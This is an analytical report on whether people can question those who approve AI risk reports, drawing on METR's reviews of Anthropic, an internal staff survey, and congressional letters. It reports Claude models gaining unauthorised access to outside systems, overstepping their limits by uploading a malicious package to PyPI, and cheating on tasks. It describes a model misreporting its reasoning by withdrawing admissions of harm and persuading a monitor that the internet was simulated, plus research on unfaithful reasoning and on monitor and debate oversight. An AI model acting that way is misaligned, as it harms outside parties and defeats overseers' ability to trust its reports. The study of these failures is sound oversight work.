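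METR suspected that Opus 4.6 could often recognise Anthropic's tests as artificial. Correspondence could not resolve this, METR's main objection, because Anthropic had not analysed in depth how often it happened or how it affected the model's behaviour. Questioning can reveal that such analysis is missing, but somebody still has to do it. METR remained "uncertain" about the claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the assessment. It still accepted that the overall risk was very low but not negligible, partly because the public had been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

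Anthropic could veto publication of this review. METR rephrased one minor point to reveal less about how the company had trained the model, and says the omission did not affect any major conclusion. Anthropic had also let METR say publicly that a review was under way, which was a useful protection because outsiders would have noticed if the review had never appeared.

### Sixteen colleagues and a missing answer

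The clearest example of what questioning can add comes from the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. It used AI research as an early indicator for other fields, and claimed that the model was not close to doing AI research on its own.

Anthropic's automated tests could no longer support this claim well, because Opus 4.6 scored near the top on most of them. So the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

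According to the model's system card, which was already public, three of the 16 had first answered that such a replacement was likely, and two had thought it was already possible. Anthropic followed up with these five and reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Anyone who compared the two documents could have seen that "none" described the answers after this follow-up.

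But the system card did not mention that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains that Anthropic disclosed this in correspondence. According to Anthropic, the respondent "was clearly answering something different". METR replied that Anthropic therefore could not count this person among those who thought the model fell short. An accurate summary would have been that, after the follow-up, 15 participants put the chance below 50 percent and one gave no direct answer.

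Anthropic also gave METR the wording of the survey, and the wording turned out to be a bigger problem than the missing answer. The lowest option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 participants had believed there was a 40 percent chance that the model could replace a junior researcher within three months, they would all have chosen that option. Anthropic could then have truthfully reported that nobody thought the model met the threshold, even though few people would find a 40 percent chance reassuring.

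The survey may also have nudged people towards that option. Participants read at the start that the company would use their answers to help decide whether to rule out the higher capability level. The key question was in a table about abilities that "we don't expect to see". Afterwards, Anthropic contacted only those whose answers implied a higher risk, so the follow-up could not have found anyone among the other 11 who had misunderstood the question in the opposite direction. METR saw no sign of strong pressure on the five, but it had read only summaries of the conversations and had not spoken to the respondents.

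METR had a further reason to distrust the survey. In an experiment it ran in 2025, experienced programmers believed AI tools had made them about 20 percent faster when they had taken 19 percent longer. METR also objected to the logic of Anthropic's argument, which an accurate count of the 16 answers would not have fixed. Even if a model can't replace researchers completely, it might run all their experiments while people choose the direction, and research could speed up dangerously.

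METR still agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. Its own tests suggested that the model could not automate research, and months of public use had produced no credible report of the model doing so. But in its summary of the original review, METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had relied on the report's evidence alone. Anthropic's conclusion was probably right, but the report's evidence did not establish it, and an approver who considered only whether the conclusion seemed right would have missed that gap.

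METR worked on this review from 6 March to 27 April. It produced two versions, one on the report as it stood and one allowing for corrections it expected Anthropic to make. The second omitted one minor issue and one significant issue, the miscounted answer. METR advised readers to use the first. Anthropic could again veto publication but didn't, and it made no redactions.

One missing answer out of 16 could hardly have changed the risk rating, but somebody could easily have caught the mistake. Anthropic had already reviewed the report internally. Any approver who had read the system card, even one who knew nothing about machine learning, could have asked what the five people eventually answered. Asking what the lowest option on the survey was would have taken more understanding of method.

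### The August report, read and then investigated

METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's next risk report in very different ways. For the section on misaligned models, published on 20 October, it read the internal version of the report and asked for nothing else. For the section on automated research, published on 5 November, it spent weeks inside the company. Some of the difference between the reviews may come from their subjects, so comparing them doesn't isolate the value of access.

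Jurkovic and colleagues still made substantial criticisms from reading alone. They thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low, but mainly because its models' abilities were limited and less because of its safeguards and alignment training. They thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic did not use its veto or its right to redact, and METR made only small changes after the company's comments and kept its conclusions.

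Three experts could therefore tell from the full text that the argument was weak, but they could not ask whether Anthropic had unpublished evidence to strengthen it, as it had for the reinforcement-learning tasks in February. If Anthropic had such evidence, their verdict was too harsh, and a few questions might have corrected it.

The section on automated research depended on whether the pace of AI progress had doubled compared with the period before AI began to speed it up. Anthropic had set that doubling as an early warning threshold. In August it said publicly that it had not reached the threshold, though SiliconANGLE noted that the company was less confident about this than before. Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its work a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

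*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less definite in private. In the report that METR read, the central estimate of the acceleration was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

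The public statement was accurate for the central estimate alone. But the gap between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in any such estimate, so it could not justify much reassurance. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. METR could see this by comparing two versions of a document and doing some arithmetic. Someone without the private version might have reached the same conclusion by asking Anthropic for its central estimate.

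METR also used interviews to estimate how fast Anthropic was improving its models. Its team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, spent eleven weeks on this and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team also examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

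METR estimated from benchmark scores that progress since October 2025 had been about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the same data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR used the interviews to look for causes that the scores could not show. Brinsa reports that one researcher said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now tried many more ideas with AI help. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Staff disagreed about how much of the acceleration came from AI. METR guessed about 80 percent, but called that figure very uncertain.

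The interviews gave METR possible explanations and showed how much the insiders disagreed, but they could not establish the size of the effect. In informal polls, staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, because staff who set up experiments faster still have to wait for computers to run them. An attester who relied on a similar poll would need to be able to explain why its figure should not be used directly.

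Readers can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to withhold information that could help other developers go faster. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether they mattered, and it listed in general terms the evidence it could and could not discuss. It told readers that they would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". News coverage then lost much of the nuance. For example, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised the finding as development around twice as fast as a year earlier.

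Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, responded in public. As Responsible Scaling Officer, he is one of the two people who approve the company's risk reports. According to Brinsa, he said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research, and that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Attesters rarely discuss the evidence like this. But McCandlish chose what to address, and posting on social media did not oblige him to answer follow-up questions.

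### Evaluators with company laptops

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving a METR team access like that of employees, so that evaluators would understand its systems nearly as well as it did. It was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and Accenture, a consultancy. These embedded evaluators must have expertise in how tests can go wrong and must not hold shares in the company they evaluate.

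Anthropic gave six METR staff company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They can use internal tools on roughly the same terms as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and the company encourages employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. In the earlier reviews, METR had to know what to ask for and wait for an answer, and Anthropic decided who would give it. An embedded evaluator who finds an odd number in a spreadsheet can now ask the person who entered it, then look at the data behind the answer.

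Anthropic also gave up its veto over what METR publishes (Сизов, 2026, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, in Ukrainian). It can still require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how it builds its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. For the two reviews METR published in November, Anthropic could redact any non-public information.

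The older terms also gave the company more influence in other ways. In September, METR (2026) published a summary of its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 before that model's release. METR had relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one staff member. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could then edit it, and METR signed off on the final text. A reader of such a summary can't tell which sentences the company changed.

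Anthropic compared the new arrangement to the resident examiners whom regulators place in large banks. But bank examiners can legally demand information, whereas METR's access depends on Anthropic's continued consent. Talking to METR is also only encouraged, so a senior executive can refuse. Even bank examiners often deferred to the banks they supervised, according to an internal report that David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, wrote for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York in 2009. People who work alongside a company's staff for months can come to share their assumptions, as nearly everyone on the Nimrod project did.

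Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, argued that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. A second team can repeat a test to see whether it gets the same result, which isn't possible with an informal conversation. An embedded evaluator who learns something important from a colleague should therefore look for a record or an experiment that confirms it.

Google, Meta and OpenAI, as well as Anthropic, took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents used inside frontier companies. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, no redacted information from any of the four had been important to its conclusions. OpenAI had also completed a similar checklist of assumptions for METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5.

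### Testimony about OpenAI's approvals

All of these questioners depended on a company's goodwill, but a lawsuit gave others the power to demand answers under oath. Elon Musk sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, arguing that they had abandoned the organisation's founding charitable purpose. Musk v. Altman went to trial in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026. Safety approvals were a side issue, but witnesses testified about several.

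Jurors watched a recorded deposition by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. She testified that Altman had told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go before the Deployment Safety Board, which reviewed releases at the time. Asked whether this was true, she said no. She said she had checked with the company's senior lawyer, found that his account differed from Altman's, and made sure the board reviewed the model. This was her recollection of private conversations, given years later.

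Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee who worked on AI policy and safety, testified that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in India before the safety board had evaluated it. She did not think the release itself was very dangerous, but she wanted the company to set a precedent of following its procedures. OpenAI's lawyers got her to concede that she thought its approach to safety was better than that of xAI, Musk's company. The concession may have helped OpenAI with the jury, but it had no bearing on whether the board had done its work.

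Witnesses testified about whether an approval had taken place, but said little about the quality of the evidence behind any approval. The lawyers had little reason to ask about test design because the dispute was over a charity's purpose. The testimony also came about three years after the events, too late to affect the releases.

Helen Toner, an OpenAI director, had got a similar answer much sooner. Keach Hagey recounts in her book *The Optimist* (2025) that in late 2022 Altman told OpenAI's board that the safety board had approved three new features of GPT-4. Toner asked for the documentation and found that the safety board had approved only one. Murati and Toner both heard that the safety board's part was settled, and both checked with someone else or the records. Neither needed an oath or technical expertise, though both held senior positions that made them hard to ignore.

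### Letters from Congress

Members of Congress have also tried to question Anthropic, though less directly. In July 2026 the company disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during three cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had only partly answered questions from Representative Greg Casar's office, which wanted to know whether there had been any other such incidents.

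There had been a fourth incident. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic's staff discovered that their automated search had missed some. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a scan of the missing transcripts revealed an incident from January involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Casar's office had asked the right question, but the company could not have answered it correctly until someone rechecked the data. An honest executive testifying under oath on the day of the July disclosure would presumably have reported only three incidents.

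Anthropic also told Congress in a letter that the incidents were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, and were not evidence that the models had misaligned goals. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic later retreated from this interpretation, and that when Nathan Calvin challenged Amodei about it, Amodei agreed that the company could have handled it better. A misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet by mistake, but this explained only how they could reach other people's systems. To learn why the models attacked those systems, someone questioning Anthropic by letter would have needed the transcripts, or at least the chance to ask a second question the same day.

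### What came from questions and what came from data

METR usually asked questions and examined records in the same review, so its work can't show how well either method would have worked alone. But it is possible to trace how reviewers learned particular facts and check whether they could have learned them another way.

| What came to light | How | What else might have revealed it |
|---|---|---|
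| Pressure on the chain of thought may not have been negligible | METR asked for details, and Anthropic investigated | Training records, for a reviewer who knew where to look |
| One of 16 staff never directly answered the survey | Correspondence | The respondents' messages |
| SHADE-Arena experiments had methodological problems | Correspondence | Possibly a repeat of the test |
| The lowest survey option covered everything below 50% | Wording of the survey, supplied by Anthropic | A question about the options |
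| One indicator put the acceleration at 1.97 | Figures in the private risk report | A question about the central estimate |
| A fourth cybersecurity incident | Anthropic assembled transcripts for METR | Probably no question, since nobody knew of it |

In most of these cases, the reviewer could have learned the same thing from either a question or the data. Questioning had the advantage when somebody in the company already knew the fact, or could easily find it, and the reviewer did not know which of thousands of files to request. Questioning was useless for the fourth incident. Asking Anthropic about the model's honesty would also have been a poor substitute for METR's own tests, which found that Opus 4.6 cheated on tasks more often than its predecessor, in 19 runs against five. METR cautions that it had not checked the two models in the same way.

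Reviewers often needed documents to ask good questions. METR knew to ask about the five survey respondents because the system card mentioned them, and about the scan of training tasks because Anthropic had described it in the report. Casar's office had no transcripts and could ask only about what the company had chosen to disclose.

The reviews took far less work than the long hearings on Sizewell B or peanut butter. METR's work on the Opus 4.6 sabotage report took three weeks, its review of the February section on automated research took about seven, and the pilot took ten. The acceleration study took two and a half people eleven weeks, or roughly half a year of one person's time. For a company that publishes a risk report every three to six months, a ten-week review is slow but possible. However, METR's formal reviews of the risk reports all appeared after the models they covered were in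 use, so the corrections improved the documents without delaying a release.

There is less evidence about the attesters themselves. METR questioned Anthropic as a company, and specialists often replied. METR's accounts of the pilot, the Opus 4.6 report and the February survey do not name the people who answered, so readers can't tell whether either approver was among them. Anthropic corrected its answer about the chain of thought after investigating, which suggests that whoever first answered did not know. An approver questioned alone might have given the same wrong answer or admitted to not knowing, and METR would have learned something different in each case.

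## Who can answer for safety work done by AI systems?

METR got useful answers from Anthropic because an employee usually knew the relevant fact or could look it up. Employees are less likely to be able to do this when an AI system did the work. At Anthropic, Claude models now write most of the code, monitor other Claude models, search the records after an incident and comment on the risk report. A person still signs the result, but may be able to read only a tiny part of the work behind it.

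### How much of the work AI does

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic added to its production software, up from a few percent in February 2025, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Some of that code presumably runs the tests and safeguards the company's risk reports rely on.

Claude also does much of the checking. According to thezvi's account of the August risk report, two Claude models read records of how staff use AI inside the company and flag suspicious behaviour. One of them, Claude Opus 4.8, also reviews code changes, and a Claude Mythos model checks training tasks for any that would reward seeking power. A second automated stage filters false alarms out of the two monitors' flags, and researchers then read about 50 of the remaining cases a week. The filter cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185,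 but in two instances it also discarded most of the true alarms. An attester who knew only that researchers read the most worrying cases would not know how many such cases never reach them.

Anthropic divided the work in a similar way after it discovered that its bioweapon filters had not covered contractors. It had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message the contractors had sent, across about 133 million exchanges, The Next Web reports. Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate attempts to test the models. Staff read the other 62 and a random 30 of the deliberate tests, about 8 percent of the flagged transcripts, and found no clear misuse. Anthropic's conclusion about the millions of unflagged exchanges depends on how often Sonnet 5 misses a dangerous one.

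Anthropic anticipated this problem in the February 2026 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It warned that once models pass the automated-research threshold and can greatly accelerate research, AI systems might do much of the analysis behind risk assessments and also be good at deception. It said developers should then consider carefully whether "much of the key evidence is suspect" because an AI system manipulated it. Anthropic already relies on AI for much of this analysis, whether or not its models have crossed that threshold.

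### Claude's review of the risk report

The August report includes Claude Mythos 5's review of its misalignment part. Claude Mythos 5 was one of the models under assessment. Anthropic gave it access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented, left out or unnecessarily redacted anything the company knew. The review took 24 minutes. Jurkovic and colleagues, the outside experts who reviewed the same part, had only the report to work from.

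Claude called the assessment candid and largely faithful but criticised it on three points, according to The Next Web. One section was "more reassuring than the full record supports". A mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and some evaluations had leaked into the training data. Anthropic had also redacted the whole account of an incident that Claude considered among the most informative about the models' alignment, when it could have published a less specific version. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them. Claude's review also disclosed that senior staff had disagreed about raising the risk rating, which an attester might not have volunteered.

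The review first acknowledged a conflict of interest, since a Claude model was judging an assessment of Claude models. The conflict weakens the praise more than the criticism. If Mythos 5 had hidden aims, it would have a reason to call the assessment sound, so its approval is poor evidence that it has none. Staff can check the criticisms against the records, for example whether the data mechanism failed, but outsiders can't do this for the redacted incident.

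### The search that missed an incident

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face. Two days later, Anthropic began checking its own cybersecurity tests for similar incidents. In these tests, Claude has to break into a machine and find a hidden piece of information. The instructions said that Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left some of the machines connected.

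By 24 July, Anthropic had identified three break-ins by Claude models. It disclosed them on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which put the number of runs reviewed at 141,006 and dated the earliest incidents to April. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar repeated that date and complained that the earliest incident had gone undetected for roughly three months.

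There had in fact been an earlier incident, the January break-in, which went unnoticed for about seven months until staff found it in August while assembling transcripts for METR. In September Anthropic explained that it had relied on an AI agent for the search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose quickly. The search had missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access.

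Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, many of them from training or from tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but no others as severe. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder cases, such as Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.

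No person could have done the wider search by hand. At one minute per transcript, someone working 1,800 hours a year would need about 85 years to read all 9.2 million. Some would take far longer than a minute to read, since the runs in which Claude attacked real systems each lasted 10 to 34 hours.

### What a signer could have said in July

If someone at Anthropic had signed the July findings, they could have vouched for the three incidents, because a person can read the transcripts of the six runs involved. They could also have said truthfully that an AI-run search had found no others, but they would have had no good grounds to say that no others existed. If they had said that the search covered every test with internet access, they would have been wrong, even if they believed it.

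Anthropic did not claim its list was complete, and it promised to update the post if details changed. But it described the 141,006 as runs "where Claude could have obtained internet access", which a reader could easily take to mean all such runs. It also did not mention that an AI agent had done the search.

Questioning in July could not have revealed the January incident, but a questioner could have asked how Anthropic knew it had searched all the relevant transcripts, and how many known incidents the search missed in testing. The answers would have shown whether anyone had checked the search.

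Staff can test whether an AI reviewer recognises incidents by planting transcripts of known incidents among those it reviews. If it finds all 100 planted transcripts, it probably misses fewer than 3 percent of similar ones. Reading a random sample is much less useful when incidents are rare. Only six of the 141,006 runs contained a known break-in, so someone who read 1,000 runs at random would have had about a 96 percent chance of seeing none.

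Neither check would have found transcripts that the agent never searched. To find those, staff needed a separate list of all the tests, perhaps from computing bills or network logs, to compare with the list the agent had searched.

Four known incidents served as a small test of the wider search. It found them all, but a search that misses half of all incidents would still find all four about 6 percent of the time. The wider search's designers also already knew what those four looked like.

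### Questioning the AI instead

If no person can explain what an AI system did, a reviewer could question the system itself. An AI model is in one respect easier to question than a laboratory analyst who has forgotten a test, because a company can return the model to any point in a stored transcript, insert a question, and repeat this with different wording. Anthropic did this with the models that had attacked real systems.

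Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository of Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. Its written reasoning repeatedly described the internet as simulated. Anthropic wrote in July that Claude had believed this, but in September said it regretted making such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

The model's answers changed with the timing and wording of the question. Shortly after it decided to upload the package, up to 88 percent of its answers acknowledged a possible effect on real systems, but almost none did by the time it published the package. When Anthropic described the question as a private note that the operators would not read, the rate rose from 13 to 27 percent.

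Follow-up questions often made the model less candid. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5 percent. When Anthropic asked why it was going ahead, the model called that figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to between 1 and 2 percent. Across all cases where the model had admitted some chance of harm, it withdrew the admission 56 percent of the time when challenged, and stopped or limited its actions only 7 percent of the time.

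Anthropic could tell from these contradictions that some of the answers were not honest reports of what the model believed, but not which ones. It learned more from experiments on the model's behaviour. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw each piece of evidence on its own judged 79 percent of it to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly recognised the evidence as real about 1 percent of the time.

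Anthropic also replayed the moment just before the model committed to the upload and added signs that the internet was real. The share of replies acknowledging that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent, but the model went ahead about as often as before. When Anthropic stated unambiguously that the host was on the public internet, the model stopped trying to upload the package by that route.

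Anyone who signed this September assessment would also have had to rely on AI, because Anthropic used AI models to classify many of the answers and could not check all of the classifications by hand. Anthropic considers comparisons between experimental conditions more reliable than any single percentage, because a grader that is too strict or too lenient affects both conditions.

### Do models' explanations match what drove their answers?

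A model's explanation can leave out what produced its answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) steered models towards wrong answers, for example by showing them multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always (A). The models often followed the pattern and gave plausible reasons for their choice. The researchers read 426 explanations for biased answers, and only one mentioned the bias.

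Newer models did better, but not reliably. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to questions and studied the cases in which a model used them (*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, 2025). Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 percent of those cases, and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, did so in 39 percent. Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind were more optimistic in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025). They found models had much more trouble hiding their intentions when a task was so hard that they had to write out the steps.

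In the Mythos 5 incident, the model wrote about whether the internet was real, so readers of its reasoning could see the question had come up. But it kept interpreting the evidence in favour of carrying on. Anthropic found no sign that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading. Someone who asks an AI system for its reasons may therefore get a full account of a biased argument, much as Gareth Jenkins may have sincerely defended Horizon.

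Anthropic has also asked its models to guess the most important weaknesses in the company's own monitoring. According to thezvi, there are some simple ways to disable the monitoring, and none of the models mentioned them, which is reassuring only if the models answered honestly.

### Debate before a weaker judge

A second AI system could also do the cross-examination. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then all at OpenAI, proposed that two models argue for opposite answers before a human judge who knows less than the models do. They hoped lies would be harder to defend than to expose.

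Early experiments gave this some support. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023), people answered questions about stories they had not read. They were right 84 percent of the time after a debate between two people who had read the story, and 74 percent after hearing from only one such person, who might be arguing for the wrong answer. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024), the debaters were AI systems, and human judges were right 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent without help.

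The judges in these experiments lacked the text, but the debaters could quote it to them. Kenton and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, also tested subjects such as mathematics, where the judge had the same information as the debaters, and found that debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. An attester deciding whether a transcript shows a break-in is closer to the position of the judges who lacked the text, since a debater can point to the relevant line.

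Long arguments are harder to judge. *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes how a dishonest debater can build an argument with so many steps that its opponent can't find the mistake, even knowing there is one. A safety case that depends on dozens of linked claims could be hard to debate for the same reason. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a form of debate in 2025 that avoids the problem under certain assumptions, but their result is theoretical.

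Debate would not have helped with the missing transcripts either, because neither debater would have known about them. Replacing the human judge with a model also adds the risk that another AI's reasoning will mislead the judge. Anthropic found that one type of AI monitor would have missed the PyPI attack because Mythos 5's reasoning persuaded the monitor that the internet was simulated.

### Machine evidence in court

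American courts face a similar problem when a lawyer offers a machine's output without an expert to explain it. Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would let a judge admit such output only if it met the conditions that Rule 702 sets for expert opinions, including sufficient data and reliable methods. The draft rule covers output that would require expert testimony if it came from a person, and it exempts the output of simple scientific instruments.

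Federal rule-makers published the draft rule in August 2025 and took public comments until 16 February 2026. On the usual timetable, it could take effect in December 2027 at the earliest, and only if the Supreme Court approved it and Congress did not block it. The Department of Justice opposed the proposal, and some critics feared that it would encourage lawyers to offer machine output without calling an expert.

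The draft would require the side offering a machine's output to show that the method works, but it would not let anyone cross-examine the machine. The explanatory note suggests asking whether someone has validated the method in circumstances similar to the case. The same test would suit an AI-run search for incidents, because good results on short, artificial transcripts would not show that an AI agent can find a break-in in a 34-hour run.

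### Signers with an AI coach

AI also makes it harder to judge human attesters by their answers. Before a meeting, an attester can give a model the risk report and METR's past reviews, ask for the fifty most likely questions, and rehearse the answers. If the questions come in writing, the model can draft the answers.

Some of this preparation is useful, because an attester who practises explaining a test may come to understand it. But it also makes good answers weaker evidence of understanding. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of all attesters understand their report, and that 90 percent of those give good answers, compared with 20 percent of the rest. An attester who answers well then has an 82 percent chance of understanding the report. If coaching raises the 20 percent to 60, that chance falls to 60 percent. A questioner can make coaching less useful by choosing a transcript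 the attester has not seen and asking, in person, how the company should score it.

### What a person can still answer for

NSPE's ethics board lets an engineer certify technicians' fieldwork after a careful and detailed review. Nobody can review 9.2 million transcripts that way, but a person can still answer for the choice of method, the checks on it and its known failure rate.

In July, an attester could have defended the decision to use an AI agent by pointing out that a slower search would have delayed the warning to organisations that did not know anyone had broken into their systems. To defend it properly, the attester would also have had to say that the faster search was less complete, and explain how the company was trying to find what it had missed.

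Some of Anthropic's safety work already has a measured failure rate. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) had Claude judge after each reply whether the conversation involved a potentially harmful request. Claude Fable 5 flagged 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94 percent of the high-priority ones, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent.

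An attester should be able to explain what those figures mean in practice. If 1,000 of a million conversations are harmful, the method would flag about 780 of them and miss 220. It would also flag nearly 10,000 harmless ones, so only about 7 percent of the conversations it flagged would be harmful. The attester should also know that the 78 percent comes from a comparison with another AI system, so it does not count harmful conversations that both the method and that system missed.

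A failure rate measured on planted examples is also useful only if the model behaves the same way on real ones. A model disposed to protect other copies of itself could report every planted incident it recognised as a test and ignore the real ones, so an attester needs some evidence that does not come from the model. In July, Anthropic acknowledged that it and its testing partner could have examined the network logs more thoroughly. Those logs could have shown that a supposedly isolated machine was contacting the internet, whatever Claude wrote.

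## What would a duty to defend a sign-off look like, and what speaks against it?

A duty to defend a sign-off would require the attester to answer questions about it from someone who can judge the answers. A company or legislature writing such a rule would have to decide who asks, who answers, what record they keep and what happens after a poor answer. Five possible designs follow, from mildest to strongest.

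| Design | Who asks | Who answers | Record | After a poor answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal challenge session before the decision | Colleagues who did not write the report | The attester, with specialists present | Each objection and how the attester met it | A challenger can hold up the approval |
| Private peer interview | Two or three outside specialists | The attester alone | Questions, answers and a finding on whether the attester understands the work | The attester tries again, signs less, or lets someone else sign |
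| Interview rights for an independent evaluator | The evaluator | The attester and any employee the evaluator chooses | Full transcript in confidence, conclusions in public | The evaluator publishes that the claim lacks support |
| Regulator's interview | Officials with expert advisers | The attester, by law | Official transcript, mostly confidential | More tests, a fine or a delayed release |
| Public hearing | A panel and opponents of the release | The attester and specialists, under oath | Published transcript | A public finding, and possibly a refusal |

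A company could introduce an internal challenge session without anyone's permission. Anthropic already asks staff to look for weak methods and missing evidence in draft risk reports, and Bowman and colleagues published a review by two named coworkers alongside their 2025 pilot. In a challenge session, the approvers themselves would have to answer colleagues' questions before deciding. Colleagues often know where a report is weak, but they face the company's deadlines too, so the session is worth little unless at least one of them can stop the approval.

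In a private peer interview, outside specialists would test whether the attester understands the work, much as California's rule 404.1 provides for engineers. The public would learn only that the attester had passed, so it would have to trust the specialists.

An independent evaluator with interview rights could insist on answers, whereas Anthropic only encourages its staff to talk to embedded evaluators. Anthropic has signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators, but that pledge does not by itself oblige any particular executive to answer their questions.

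The scope of the right matters too. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only outside investigation of how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They were limited to seven questions agreed in advance, they could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything that was not public. Anthropic corrected its first answer about the chain of thought only because METR asked for details. An inquiry with a fixed list of questions might have had to accept that first answer.

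*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, includes staff interviews at each of four levels of scrutiny. At the lowest level, auditors ask key staff about governance and reporting lines. At the next, they ask people across the company how it makes decisions in practice. At the highest, they can interview staff at short notice. If a company refuses access without a good reason, auditors should count the refusal against it (an "adverse inference"). An evaluator with no legal powers could apply the same rule to an attester who declined an interview.

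A regulator's interview would mostly need new law, because an approver can presumably decline to join the European Commission's structured dialogue. Officials could punish false answers and, if the law allowed it, delay a release. They would also have to hire or borrow people who understand the tests.

A public hearing would let opponents of a release question the attester, but such hearings can be slow, as those on Sizewell B and peanut butter were. They also suit only some questions. The public has a strong claim to a say in how much risk is tolerable, but discussing in public the details of what a bioweapon filter misses would help people evade it.

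### Effective challenge in banks

American bank regulators have considered who should ask the questions. Banks use statistical models to estimate, for example, how many borrowers will default, and a faulty model can be very expensive. In 2011 regulators issued guidance calling for "effective challenge" of these models. The Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced that guidance on 17 April 2026 but kept the idea.

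The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) defines effective challenge as critical analysis by objective experts who assess a model's risks and get it changed where necessary. They need the expertise to criticise the model, enough independence to stay objective, and the "organizational standing and influence to effect any change". A challenger who lacks any of these achieves little, because an expert without standing can be ignored, and an executive with the power to stop a release can't tell which ones to stop without expertise. The colleagues who comment on Anthropic's draft risk reports probably have the expertise but not the standing.

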